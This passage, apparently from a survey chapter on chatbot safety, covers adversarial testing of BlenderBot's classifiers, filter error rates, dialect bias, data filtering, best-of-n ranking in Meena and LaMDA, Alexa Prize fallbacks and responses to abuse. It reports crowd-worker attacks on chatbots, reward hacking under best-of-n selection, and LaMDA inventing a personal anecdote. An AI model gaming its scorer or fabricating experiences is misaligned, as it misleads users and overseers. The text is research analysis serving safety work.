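Nobody attacked the best system directly, either. The 180 conversations were attacks on six chatbots, 30 for each. These included plain BlenderBot, two systems with earlier classifiers and two with baked-in safety, but not the one with the classifier trained on attacks, which the team could build only after the workers had finished. The test therefore reused tricks that people had developed against other systems. The workers got better at attacking during a conversation, which suggests that a determined user would find new tricks that worked. The system's known failures were obvious. When one worker asked whether it would kill someone if nobody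 could see, it answered that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could.

People also disagree about what counts as unsafe. When crowd workers labelled the kind of offence in the adversarial messages, their agreement on whether a message was offensive at all was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked for its least favourite country, BlenderBot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. The team lists this reply as a failure, but many people would see nothing wrong with it. All the judges were English speakers in the United States, and the team kept only examples on which several agreed, so it may have discarded remarks that offend a small group.

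For these reasons, the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. During the original attacks, workers got offensive replies 29% of the time from plain BlenderBot, 19% and 24% from the two baked-in versions, and 10% from the system with the standard classifier. The team warns against reading much into these figures because the workers' skill changed over time, but the figures give the same ranking of the three approaches.

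### What a filter lets through

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags. Let a system produce N replies a day, a fraction u of them unsafe, and let the filter have recall r and false positive rate f. Then

unsafe replies sent = N × u × (1 − r)

good replies blocked = N × (1 − u) × f

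A hypothetical service generates a million replies a day, 1% of them unsafe, and screens them with a filter that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 9,000 of the 10,000 unsafe replies, so 1,000 reach users. It also blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 good ones. More than half of its flags are mistakes, despite the low false positive rate, because good replies outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1.

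For a user, the errors add up over a conversation. One reply in 1,000 is now unsafe. If errors are independent, the chance that a 20-reply conversation contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

Without the filter, about 18% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. But the filter needlessly replaces at least one good reply with a change of subject in about 18% of conversations. These estimates assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely. The chatbots in the Facebook study gave offensive replies to about a third of offensive messages and 13% of safe ones. Unsafe replies therefore tend to be concentrated in a few hostile conversations, so fewer users see them than the estimates suggest, but those users see more of them.

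Designers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the classifier flags a message. A stricter setting with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate would let through only 100 unsafe replies a day but block 49,500 good ones. If designers instead improved the dialogue model so that it wrote only 1,000 unsafe replies a day, the original filter would also let through 100. It would still block 9,990 good replies, and over 90% of its flags would be mistakes.

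The same calculation gives a worse result for the adversarial test, where 94.4% of replies were acceptable. If errors are again independent, a user who sent 20 messages as difficult as those in the test would have about a 68% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. A company can say that a system with that classifier is much safer than plain BlenderBot, but it cannot promise that a persistent attacker will fail.

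### Whose language the filter blocks

The false positive rate is an average, and some groups of users have a higher rate than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), a team from Berkeley and the University of Washington, led by a different Xu, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They trained it further on harmless comments, steered it with PPLM, steered it with a second, small language model (GeDi), or had it write ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

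All four methods reduced toxic output, and all four worked less well for African-American English. The team gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in that dialect and 50 in what the study calls White-Aligned English, and asked crowd workers to compare the continuations with plain GPT-2's. Quality fell for both groups, but more for the African-American tweets, where the continuations tended to go off topic with every method. The models also became worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

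Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American tweets as on their White-Aligned equivalents. This ratio grew with the strength of every control method for which the team could measure it. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, which is more extreme than designers would use, the ratio was nearly 400 to 1.

The Berkeley team traces the problem to the labels. Crowd workers who do not know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect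 were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias comes from the labelling.

A twofold difference matters over a whole conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages from most people and 2% from speakers of one dialect, the chance of at least one needless interruption in 20 harmless messages is 18% for the first group and 33% for the second. The Facebook team cited Sap's finding but did not test its own classifiers for the same difference.

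Newer systems show the same bias as the classifiers of 2020. Preference training uses a reward model to score replies in place of human judges. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agree with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on the same material in mainstream English, and that they steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the user writes in the dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators, including whether they simply react to unusual spelling. Random typos hardly changed the filters' accuracy, but the grammar of some dialects changed it substantially. Indian English had almost no effect, so the errors depend on the particular dialect and not just on its distance from standard English.

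Removing flagged text from the training data does not avoid the problem, because a biased classifier then determines which text is left out. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters developers apply to training data disproportionately remove African American Language.

### Whether cleaning the data still helps

The Facebook experiments left it unclear whether designers should clean the training data if they will correct the model afterwards anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that it may be better to leave some toxic language in. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The toxicity scores below, from 0 to 100, are for the models' continuations of texts about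 minority groups, and lower is better.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but was less toxic after every correction. Steering here means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, as with persona vectors. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity by about 84%, while weak steering raised it by only about 3%. Steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

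Li and colleagues think the explanation lies in how a network stores concepts. It has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v_i is the direction for feature i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

A feature's entanglement is the size of its overlap with the most similar other feature. If the value for toxicity is 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along some unrelated feature. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a feature's entanglement fell as the share of data containing it rose. In the 1-billion-parameter models, simple classifiers could identify toxic text from the activations more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

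The models were small, and the team tested continuations of text rather than conversations. An automatic attack with optimised prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model. With 200 prompts for each, that difference could be chance. The 4chan model's advantage under attack, where the Facebook team expected cleaned models to fail, is therefore the least certain part of the result.

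O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of material. They wanted models that anyone could download but that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and they tested for this knowledge with harmless technical questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total, and they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the technical questions but about as well on other subjects. They still did badly on the technical questions after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after the initial training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

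O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible because knowledge differs from a propensity such as rudeness. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, and a model that was not trained on those documents cannot easily infer the facts. Insults need no special knowledge, since a model trained on ordinary English already has the words and a hostile user can supply the rest. In support, the team found that models another group had trained on data filtered to remove harmful and toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The distinction is still a hypothesis, and filtering out knowledge has a similar weakness, since models trained without the technical material could still answer questions about it when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

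*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests why filtering out a medical subject and filtering out toxic text have different effects when developers later train a model to refuse. If the filter has removed the medical subject, the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it uses familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. Removing individual tokens about a dangerous subject made refusals easier to train, but removing whole documents worked less well.

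Most developers have not cleaned their data as thoroughly as the Facebook team did. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules that exclude certain websites and explicit profanity but remove little of the harmful content. Developers who filter more carefully combine filtering with later training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers used automated filters to remove sexual content and personal information from the initial data. They then trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, and trained the final model to reproduce the behaviour of both.

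## Choosing among many candidate replies: Meena and LaMDA

When a filter rejected one of BlenderBot's replies, the system changed the subject. A network that samples its replies can instead generate several, and a program can pick one. Google's Meena generated 20 replies to each message and its successor LaMDA generated 16, but the user saw only one. This gave the designers a second way to control the replies, because they could change the rule for picking one without changing the network.

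### Meena's 20 candidates

Meena drew its 20 candidates independently at a temperature of 0.88 and sent the one to which the network assigned the highest probability. Adiwardana and colleagues call this sample-and-rank. The ranking tends to discard samples in which an unlikely word led to nonsense.

The quality score used for Meena was the average of two percentages, the share of replies that were sensible and the share that were specific. A trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sense and 0% for specificity, an average of 35%. People chatting with each other averaged 86%. Choosing from 20 candidate replies instead of generating only one raised Meena's average by about 10 points.

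Increasing the number of samples from 20 to 400 made the replies less sensible and hardly more specific. The question about liking the ocean suggests why. Beam search's top reply, "Why don't you like the ocean?", makes no sense as an answer, yet the network gave it a far higher probability than any of the ten sampled replies. Drawing more samples makes such a reply more likely to appear, and ranking by probability will then choose it.

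Two further changes raised Meena's average from 72% to 79%. One was to sample from only the 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1, which added two points. The other was a rule against repetition, which appeared towards the end of about a third of conversations. For example, Meena told one user five times that it would love to go to Japan. The rule deleted any candidate that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, and the average rose by another five points. The final version also used a classifier to remove potentially toxic or sensitive candidates, so the rule may not account for all five points.

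### How LaMDA scored its own replies

Ranking replies by probability favours what people would probably have said, so it is still imitation. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) replaced this ranking with predictions of how people would judge each reply. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena was trained on. Half of the data came from conversations on public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code.

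The team then wrote down what it meant by a safe reply. The rules excluded insults, but also medical and financial advice, conspiracy theories, and taking sides for or against a political candidate. Crowd workers and other participants held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some ordinary, some on sensitive subjects, and some meant to provoke unsafe replies. Three workers checked each of about 48,000 replies, and a reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. About 86% of the replies were safe by this standard.

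For quality, five workers judged whether each reply in another 6,400 conversations was sensible, specific and interesting. The paper gives the number of turns as 121,000 in one place and 61,000 in another. Thoppilan and colleagues report that the labelled data amounted to less than 0.001% of the data used in the first stage of training.

LaMDA learned from these labels through the ordinary next-token objective. Each training example consisted of a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and a rating. For instance, the reply "not much" to "What's up?" came with the word "sensible" and the number 1. LaMDA learned to predict the number, and the probability it gave to the desired rating became the reply's score. Each score took only a few more tokens, because LaMDA had already processed the conversation while generating the reply. A separate classifier would have had to process the whole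 conversation again.

In use, the system removed every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30. The scores are 3.00 and 3.65, so the livelier reply ranks higher despite the triple weight on making sense.

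Designers can change the threshold or the weights without retraining anything, and Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds. For a version that recommended music, they ranked replies containing a YouTube link higher. That version still failed to recommend music in about 9% of its replies and gave a broken link in about 7%. A ranking rule can favour a link only when some candidate contains one, and the link it favours may not work.

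### Before and after

Besides selecting among candidates, the team used LaMDA's scores to filter 2.5 million turns of its original dialogue data down to 800,000 good ones, then trained the network further on those. The purpose, according to Google Research's blog post *LaMDA*, was to raise the share of good candidates. The gains in the middle column of the table therefore combine better candidates with better selection, and the published results do not separate the two. The last column adds training in the use of search tools.

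| Share of replies | First stage only | With quality and safety training | With search tools as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 67.9% | 73.2% |

The extra training cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12.0% to 4.8%, or from about 175 to about 70 of the 1,458 in the test. Increasing size alone helped much less, as Thoppilan and colleagues had expected of networks trained only to match their data. Without the extra training, a 2-billion-parameter model gave safe replies 84.8% of the time, only 3.2 points below the largest model, which was nearly 70 times its size. With the extra training, the small model reached 93.8%, higher than the largest model without it.

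The test conversations came from the same adversarial collection as the training labels, which favours LaMDA just as the Facebook test favoured its best classifier. Most participants also found common problems but missed rare ones. LaMDA's 95.2% cannot be compared with the Facebook percentages because the rules and the attacks differed.

The scores also measured only the qualities the team had thought to include. When someone asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA said it had mocked a girl's hair in first grade and apologised to her by name. None of the safety rules prohibited inventing personal experiences, and a made-up anecdote is likely to score well for being specific and interesting.

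Selection alone could not fix factual errors, because all 16 candidates may contain one. The "grounded" row covers replies that make claims about the outside world and gives the share whose claims a known source supported. To raise this share, the team trained LaMDA to check and rewrite its drafts, using 40,000 turns in which crowd workers had done the same and 9,000 turns labelled correct or incorrect. In one conversation, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched twice, found no support, and instead mentioned her work in Japanese flower arrangement. In the final test, more than a quarter of replies with factual claims still lacked support.

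Google later used selection in Bard, a public chatbot built on LaMDA, which it opened to early access in March 2023 (9to5Google, 2023). Google's *An overview of Bard* describes the same sequence of drafting several replies, checking them against safety parameters and ranking those that pass.

### When every candidate is unsafe

Plain BlenderBot gave unacceptable replies to 45% of the adversarial conversations in the Facebook test. Imagine a system that writes 16 candidates, each unsafe with probability 0.45 regardless of the others, and a filter that makes no mistakes. The chance that the filter rejects all 16 is

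0.45¹⁶ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. On this calculation, a system would almost never need a fallback.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. The 16 candidates answer the same message and come from the same network, so whatever makes one unsafe often affects the others. If p is the probability that a candidate is unsafe in a given conversation, the chance that all n candidates fail is the average of pⁿ over conversations. This is always at least as large as the average of p raised to the power n, and it can be vastly larger. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, which keeps the overall rate at 45%. All 16 candidates then fail in

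0.9¹⁶ / 17 ≈ 1.1%

of conversations, nearly 4,000 times as often as before. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 cuts this to about 0.1%, at twice the cost in computation.

Drawing more candidates does not help in contexts where every candidate is unsafe. If these make up 5% of contexts, at least 5% of contexts need a fallback, whether the system draws 16 candidates or 16,000. A model trained to agree warmly with its partner might produce only unsafe candidates whenever a user makes a bigoted remark. Lowering that share requires changing the network or the text it receives, and Google's further training on 800,000 selected turns may have done so.

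A real filter also makes mistakes, and in these conversations extra candidates make the outcome worse. With one candidate, a filter with 90% recall lets the unsafe reply through 10% of the time and calls for the fallback otherwise. With 16 unsafe candidates and independent misses, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

and the system then sends an unsafe reply, since nothing else is left to rank. Misses on similar replies will usually go together, which lowers the figure, but drawing more candidates still gives the filter more chances to be wrong.

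### Choosing the replies that the scorer overrates

Ranking can also select for the scorer's errors, because a reply can come top either by being good or by being overrated. If quality and the scorer's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount among candidates, then half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average candidate is error. The winner should still be better than average, but by less than its score indicates.

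If the scorer makes rare but large errors, sampling more candidates can make the chosen reply worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a bad reply that the scorer rates above everything else. With 16 candidates, the system sends such a reply 1.6% of the time, and with 400 it does so 33% of the time. If half of all candidates are good, 16 draws almost always include a good one, so the other 384 mainly increase the chance of sending a bad reply.

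Developers now call this kind of selection best-of-n, and usually score the candidates with a reward model or with another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when the score improves without a matching improvement in quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from this when n, the number of candidates, is large. The paper lists several remedies, including combining scorers and using a softer rule that does not always pick the top candidate, and reports that earlier attempts have had varying success.

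*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-n, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. With the paper's own method, accuracy kept rising over the range tested. This method draws on pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming the worst about options poorly represented in the training data. The decline is easy to see in mathematics because a program can check the answers, but in open conversation the designers might see only the rising score.

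A scorer can also fail by giving every candidate the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that selection depends on telling apart replies to the same prompt, which a judge may do badly even if its ratings agree well with the correct ones overall. In the paper's example, the best of four candidates has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

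How much a better scorer could still improve results depends on the task. *Skill-RM* (2026) had a scorer choose among ten answers written by the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On GSM8K, its choices were correct 97.8% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a simpler scorer and 97.9% for a perfect chooser. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the new scorer was still far below the perfect chooser.

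According to *Safety Game* (2025), many production systems generate several candidates and then rank, filter or combine them. The paper instead proposes adding a safe fallback to every set of candidates, so that the system always has at least one acceptable option. The system then chooses the probability of sending each reply to maximise helpfulness, while limiting how much riskier the result may be than always sending the fallback. This limit is only as reliable as the safety scores it is based on.

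## What to say when no reply is acceptable: fallbacks in the Alexa Prize chatbots

A system that rejects all its candidate replies still has to send something. Designers can ensure that a fallback is inoffensive by writing it themselves, but they can't know which messages it will have to answer. University teams faced this problem with real users in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. Their systems combined scripts with neural networks, so the teams also needed rules for when to use each.

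Alexa users in the United States could say "let's chat" and reach one of the competing bots at random. When they ended the conversation, Alexa invited them to rate it from 1 to 5. None of the top three bots in the previous competition had used neural generation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal, which used it only in certain places. The bot finished with an average rating of 3.6, within 0.1 of the highest.

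### One message through Chirpy Cardinal

Chirpy Cardinal consisted of more than a dozen response generators, each a separate program for one kind of conversation. The one for films followed a handwritten script. Another recognised requests for medical, legal or financial advice and replied that the bot could not answer them. All the generators ran at the same time on every turn, and each returned either nothing or a reply with one of five priorities.

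| Priority, highest first | When a generator used it |
|---|---|
| Force start | It should take over, even from a conversation that is going well |
| Strong continue | It is already leading the conversation and has a good next reply |
| Can start | It could begin here but should not interrupt a good reply |
| Weak continue | It is already leading the conversation but has only a poor next reply |
| Universal fallback | Only for the two fallback generators |

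The system sent the reply with the highest priority, and a fixed ranking of the generators broke ties. If the chosen reply gave the user nothing to respond to, the system ran the generators again and added a question or new topic from one of them. The team called this addition a prompt.

The main neural component was a version of GPT-2 trained on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and the other sympathises. Each discussion opened with a handwritten question, such as what the user did to relax. The network then generated 20 candidate replies for each turn, and the system usually picked one that contained a question. If fewer than a third of the candidates contained a question, the system sent one without a question and handed over to another generator. These discussions averaged 2.75 bot replies. The team kept them short because most conversations with the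 network became incoherent within a few turns, as it asked for things the user had already said and confused its own remarks with the user's.

In a sample conversation that the team wrote, the bot asks which musical instrument the user would be, and the user replies "what do you find interesting". Alexa's transcripts have no punctuation, so a classifier identifies the message as a question and the system adds a question mark, which makes GPT-2 more likely to answer. No script applies to the message, which contains no offensive phrase and names no film, and every generator except the two fallbacks returns nothing.

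The neural fallback then uses the same GPT-2 network to write a reply. It discards candidates that ask a question or give advice, and sends a single sentence: "I like the violin, but I'm more of a classical music player." A template immediately offers to talk about Neo, a film character the user mentioned earlier. The user agrees, and the bot returns to a topic it has material for.

If the neural fallback had produced nothing, the bot would have said "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that." This sentence comes from the last generator, which always returns a reply. The team thought it made users feel ignored, and had added the neural fallback to avoid it.

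### Keeping the network on a short lead

A later paper by Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), also called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, describes the version that came second of nine in the next competition, with an average rating of 3.58. The generator that had produced the last response now kept the turn by default. Other generators could still take over by claiming a higher priority, but they seldom did, because frequent takeovers made conversations choppy.

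The team replaced GPT-2 with a smaller, faster copy of BlenderBot. After about seven turns, it began to say things like "I have to go", because it was trained on crowd workers' short conversations, in which people say goodbye at about that point. The team blocked such phrases and made the network give up the turn after five replies. They also tried DialoGPT on 517 excerpts from earlier conversations, but 18% of its replies were dirty jokes or other unsuitable material. Further training on the sympathetic conversations made its replies almost identical to those of the GPT-2 version, so the team did not use it.

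In other places, the network only completed a sentence that the designers had begun. When a user described a personal problem, the script could supply "That sounds frustrating. I hope that" and the network might add "she feels better soon." This guaranteed a sympathetic opening, but the rest might not make sense. Scripts also handled 18 kinds of interruption, such as complaints that the bot had misheard, questions about its age and requests to play a song. After replying, the bot either returned to the earlier conversation or changed the subject.

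The order of the fallbacks stayed the same. The network's reply came first, now with any questions deleted, and the fixed sentence came last.

### When Athena's filters removed everything

The University of California, Santa Cruz, entered a more heavily scripted bot in the same competition. In *Athena 2.0* (Patil, Reed and colleagues, 2023), generators returned nothing when they had no useful reply, and otherwise could return several candidates in case a filter removed some. The system discarded profane and repetitive candidates and passed the rest to Amazon's classifier for offensive speech. Because the classifier wrongly flagged replies containing harmless words such as "king", "president" and "saturated", the team hid those words from it. A trained ranking model then chose among the remaining candidates.

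Sometimes a chatbot had no acceptable reply because a program had crashed, no generator could keep to the required topic, or the filters had rejected every candidate. A fallback module then used a template, usually to introduce a topic the conversation had not yet covered. After doing this several times, it asked the user to choose a topic instead.

Athena's designers wrote every word of its fallback, which usually did not address the user's message. Chirpy Cardinal instead used a neural fallback that was meant to respond to what the user had said, but its designers could not know in advance what it would generate.

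The Santa Cruz team built two neural generators but kept both out of Athena's main version because they were too slow or too unreliable. Raters compared one generator's replies with Athena's existing ones in 1,020 conversations. About 69% of the generator's replies made sense, 54% fitted the conversation, and 32% were at least as good as Athena's. One reply to a user who liked big cats was a request for the cat's name. Patil and colleagues still thought the generator might be useful where the scripts had no good reply.

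### What users thought of the scripts

Chirpy Cardinal's first version received higher ratings when more of its turns came from its film script or its largely scripted discussion of the coronavirus pandemic, and lower ratings when more came from either fallback. The fallbacks may not have caused the lower ratings, since they were used only when every other generator had failed and the conversation was probably already going badly. Athena's conversations in which users asked for forbidden advice received very low ratings, which Patil and colleagues attribute to adversarial users, who tend to ask such questions. Only about 20% of Athena's users left a rating.

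The opening of a conversation allows a slightly better comparison. In Chirpy Cardinal's later version, the average rating was 3.64 when the food script handled the second turn (606 conversations) and 3.49 when the neural network did (1,684 conversations). The team did not assign these turns at random, and the food script may have handled more of the users who gave clear answers. The team still found the result convincing enough to open every conversation with food.

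Scripts also let designers decide whether the bot agrees with its users, which nobody had decided for BlenderBot. For the first Chirpy Cardinal, the team collected 900,000 opinions from Twitter and approved 1,012 of them by hand, on 109 harmless topics such as animals and food. They then tested three policies on different users and asked whether the users wanted to keep sharing opinions. About 59% said yes when the bot always agreed with them, and the same share did when it heard their reasons and then disagreed. About 53% said yes when the bot disagreed at once and then let the user convince it. Constant agreement therefore had no advantage over disagreeing after hearing the user's reasons, at least on harmless topics.

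Users did not seem to mind scripted replies, and often preferred them, as long as the script suited what they had said. The drawback was that some conversations had no suitable script. Paranjape and colleagues wanted to avoid a disaster like Tay, but admit that their simple blocks on sensitive topics also prevented sincere conversation about difficult subjects.

Scripts make a system more predictable only in proportion to the share of turns they handle. Suppose 2% of a network's replies are unacceptable and the network produces a quarter of the system's replies. Its unacceptable replies then make up 0.5% of the total. To reduce this to 0.1%, the designers would have to use scripts for 95% of replies. If the network is a fallback, its rate of unacceptable replies may be higher than 2%, because it replies only to messages that the scripts could not handle.

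A network also takes time to reply, which matters more in speech than in text because the user hears silence. BlenderBot's smaller copy took just under a second on average and up to two seconds. To shorten the wait, Chi and colleagues started it at the beginning of every turn and discarded the result if a script answered. In their generator for video games, Patil and colleagues used greedy search, which was faster than beam search but produced worse replies.

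### Which replies to abuse people find appropriate

Abusive messages are an obvious place for a scripted reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations between customers and a bot for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexual. They condensed this abuse into 109 typical messages and sent them to commercial assistants, older rule-based bots, systems trained on data, and chatbots for adults. Crowd workers rated whether the replies would be acceptable in a workplace.

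Polite refusals had the highest average rating, 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by saying nothing at 0.45. Flirting and insulting the user back both averaged 0.34. Ratings varied widely within each type of reply, partly depending on the rater's age. People aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.31, compared with about 0.44 from younger groups. Ratings also depended on the message being answered. Evasive answers were among the lowest-rated replies to questions about the bot's gender or sexuality but were the highest-rated replies to demands for sex.

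One system was a network trained on Reddit messages after the researchers had removed all those containing abusive words. It scored no better than two of the adult chatbots, and 44% of its replies could be read as flirtatious. When a user said they loved watching porn, it answered "Please tell me more about that!", which would be a friendly reply if the user had mentioned almost any other hobby.

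The raters in this study only read the exchanges, so their scores do not show which replies make people stop being abusive. Chin and Yi had tried to study this in 2019 by comparing evasive, empathetic and retaliatory replies and recording how users felt afterwards. They hoped that emotions such as guilt would eventually end the abuse. However, the researchers had told their participants to be abusive, and Cercas Curry and Rieser doubted that such people would react as real abusers do. In *Empathy is all you need* (2020), Chin, Molefi and Yi recommended the empathetic style.

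### Which replies stop it

Chirpy Cardinal's team tested ways of replying to abusive users. When a user's message matched a list of offensive phrases, the bot replied using one of eight strategies, and the team measured how often the user was offensive again in the same conversation. Some versions of the replies included the user's name, as in "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter."

| Reply to the offensive message | Without name | With name |
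|---|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 52.0% | 63.8% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Politely declines and changes the subject | 58.3% | 34.6% |
| Confronts the user and changes the subject | 56.7% | not tested |
| Empathises and changes the subject | 46.1% | not tested |

The margins of error are 4 to 7 percentage points. The team concluded that a polite refusal with the user's name and a change of subject worked better than empathy. But the empathetic reply did not use the name, and it did better than the same kind of refusal without the name (46.1% against 58.3%, where lower is better). The experiment therefore supports using the name more clearly than it supports refusal over empathy. Changing the subject made no detectable difference.

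A bot can use a name only if the user has given one, and people who give their names may be more cooperative to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the name to "Why did you say that?" was associated with more repeat offences. The team suggests that including the name in a question invites users to defend themselves. The measure also counts a user who leaves in disgust as a success, because that user can't offend again in the same conversation.

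Even with the best strategy, about a third of these users remained abusive. The team kept the same basic approach for the later version, with a calming statement, the user's name and a new topic.

### Fallbacks that mention the question

A fixed fallback such as "I'm not sure about that" doesn't show that the system has understood the message. *Saying No is An Art* (Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues, 2020) describes fallbacks that repeat part of the user's question. For example, if someone asks a flight-booking bot to put them through to the Indian prime minister, the bot replies that it isn't sure how they can talk to Narendra Modi and offers to book a flight.

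The team built one version from nine grammatical templates. A program analyses the question, rearranges its words and swaps the pronouns, so that "How can I join MIT?" becomes "I am not sure how you can join MIT." The templates could handle only 54.6% of a set of questions from Quora. For wider coverage, the team trained a network called T5 on 100,000 pairs of questions and fallbacks. They paired each fallback with a paraphrase of the question that had produced it, so the network would learn to reword questions as well as rearrange them.

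| | Templates | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 54.6% | 100% |
| Grammatical replies | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 3.66 |
| New words per reply | 0.91 | 2.57 |

The network's replies were less relevant because they added things the user had not said. For example, one user asked about the effect of withdrawing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes in India. The templates produced a clumsy but accurate reply saying the bot was unsure of the effect. The network generated a reply saying the bot was unsure of its own views on Modi's decision, although the question had not mentioned Modi or asked for the bot's views. This could be a problem for a company that uses the fallback to keep its bot out of politics.

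The team recommends contextual fallbacks for toxic questions as well as unfamiliar ones, but these templates copy the user's words, so a refusal built from an insulting question may repeat the insult. Designers could prevent this by using the fixed sentence when a safety classifier flags the question and a contextual fallback otherwise. Shrivastava and colleagues had people rate single replies and did not test whether users preferred contextual fallbacks in live conversation.

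### How assistants in 2026 respond to abuse

Current assistants usually write their own refusals, so the wording varies with the model. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with scripted conversations in English and Chinese. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns, the user moved from neutral language through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Three other language models labelled each reply by majority vote.

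Each model had 48 of these conversations. The table gives results for four of the models at the fifth turn. A reply counted as ending the conversation only if it offered no way to resume. It counted as stepping back if it paused or withdrew but did not rule out further help.

| Model | Ends the conversation | Steps back | Does some of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | – |
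| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 7 |

Gemini tended to close with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" and never objected to the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 objected to it in 47 of the 48 conversations and offered further help in all of them, but seldom gave any in the same reply. Measuring only refusals would miss this difference. The labels agreed less well with those of human coders for stepping back than for ending a conversation, so they are less reliable for stepping back.

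Even a clear announcement that the conversation is over may have no effect. In four conversations, a model made this announcement at the fourth turn, but the researchers sent the next abusive message anyway, and only one of the four replies announced an ending again. Chirpy Cardinal's replies to abuse came from a program that ran on every turn, whereas these models generated a new reply each time. An ending is final only if the company builds it into the software around the model. Guey and colleagues note that some deployed systems can end a narrow class of abusive conversations.

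The researchers added no instructions of their own to the models, whereas a company deploying one would normally tell it how to behave. The abusive users were scripts, so the study doesn't show whether the models' replies calm anyone down.

### Handing the conversation to a person

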